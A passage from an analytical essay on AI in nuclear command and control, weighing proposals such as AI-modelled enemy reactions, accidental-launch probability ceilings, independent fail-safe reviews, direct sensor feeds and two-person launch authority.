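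AI could also give a president more time. In November 1979 the officers took almost six minutes to decide that the attack was not real. If software could give them a sound assessment in two, the president would gain four minutes, which is a lot when he has fewer than ten. But this makes a mistaken launch less likely only if he can use those minutes to think. Cotton's phrase about accelerating decisions could mean that faster staff work would give him that time, or that the whole process would end sooner.

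Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, wants AI to do more than provide warning. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he opposes giving it any authority over launches or targets, but thinks planners should use AI models of foreign leaders to estimate how an enemy would react to a strike. In his example, the United States destroys a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear attack on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat this as one input among several. He argues that it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it predicts such reactions better than people do.

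The argument is sound if its condition holds, but nobody can check whether it does. Testing whether a model's 10 per cent estimates are accurate would require comparing many such forecasts with what happened, and no country has ever bombed a Chinese naval base on Hainan, so there are no outcomes to compare. Human experts have the same problem, but "10 per cent" looks more like a measurement than an expert's "probably not", which sounds unsure. Peters's model would be more useful for suggesting reactions that planners had overlooked than for estimating how likely they were.

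Some writers think the debate focuses too much on machines taking over. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate a launch, and that arms racing and miscalculation are the real dangers. This is probably right about what governments intend, and it strengthens the case for safeguards that address what information people see and how long they have to think about it.

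### What the proposed safeguards would change

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. The main proposals differ widely in what they would require.

Saltini and Pan want governments to set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, for example 1 in 10 million a year. They borrow the idea from civil nuclear power, where American regulators decided in 1986 that a large release of radioactive material from a reactor accident should happen less than once in a million years of operation. Engineers would draw an event tree, which starts from an error and follows each safeguard that might catch it.

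Suppose a system produces a serious false report of an attack once every two years. Other equipment misses 1 in 1,000 of these reports, people miss 1 in 100 of the rest, and any report that both miss leads to a launch. The risk is 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 200,000 a year, which is 50 times the ceiling. If automation bias leads people to accept half of the false reports that the equipment missed, the risk rises to 1 in 4,000 a year. On these figures, human review reduces the risk by a factor of 100 when people check properly but only by a factor of two with automation bias, and either case would satisfy a promise of human control.

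The weakness is that the numbers are hard to find. To show from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that it met the ceiling, a state would need about 30 million years of operation without an accidental launch. Estimates would have to come from simulations and guesses about human error, which Saltini and Pan admit is hard to quantify. Soviet designers had a similar rule about asteroids, which nobody could test either. The exercise would still require a government to list every route to a mistaken launch and reconsider the worst ones. Saltini and Pan accept that it might show that no configuration is safe enough.

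Williams proposes regular, independent fail-safe reviews of nuclear systems that look specifically for AI. These would first produce an inventory of where AI is used, which governments may not have. Shanahan suggests that analysts disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options, which would help keep the inventory up to date. A government can do all this alone and in secret, without trusting an adversary. But developers update AI models often, and each important change would need its own review. Reviewers also need the power to have AI removed from a system.

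A government could allow AI to detect missiles and look for faulty equipment but forbid it to judge whether an attack is under way or to recommend a nuclear strike. This rule would be clearer than a general requirement for "human control", and crews could follow it. Saltini and Pan object that fixed rules go out of date and do not guarantee any level of safety. A more immediate problem is that a ban inside the command system would not stop AI-written intelligence from reaching it, so the government would also have to require disclosure of AI use.

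Fusion software combines several sources into one picture, which could remove the protection that direct sensor data gave officers in 1979 and 1980. The remedy is to keep at least one satellite feed and one radar feed that bypass the software, and to require crews to check them before raising an alarm. Saltini and Pan support the general principle of layered safeguards that are very unlikely to fail together. These checks would take a little time and require some duplicate equipment, but would catch most errors that begin in the software. They would not help if the sensors correctly detected a missile but the software misinterpreted it.

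A declaration by a group of Nobel laureates, quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, calls on nuclear-armed states to allow more time for checking information and to require at least two people for any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two-person requirement would end the US president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike. It would guard against one person's panic or illness, but two people who read the same screen can make the same mistake, so the second should have another source of information. The requirement would also make it easier for an enemy to prevent retaliation by killing leaders, unless successors for both people were ready.

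More time to decide would help most, because it makes every other check easier to use. If a president did not have to respond before the warheads landed, officers could look at the raw data, ask where an assessment had come from and telephone the other side. Governments could gain that time by giving up launch on warning. Doing so would not require them to define AI or inspect software, but they would have to accept that they might lose the missiles in their silos.
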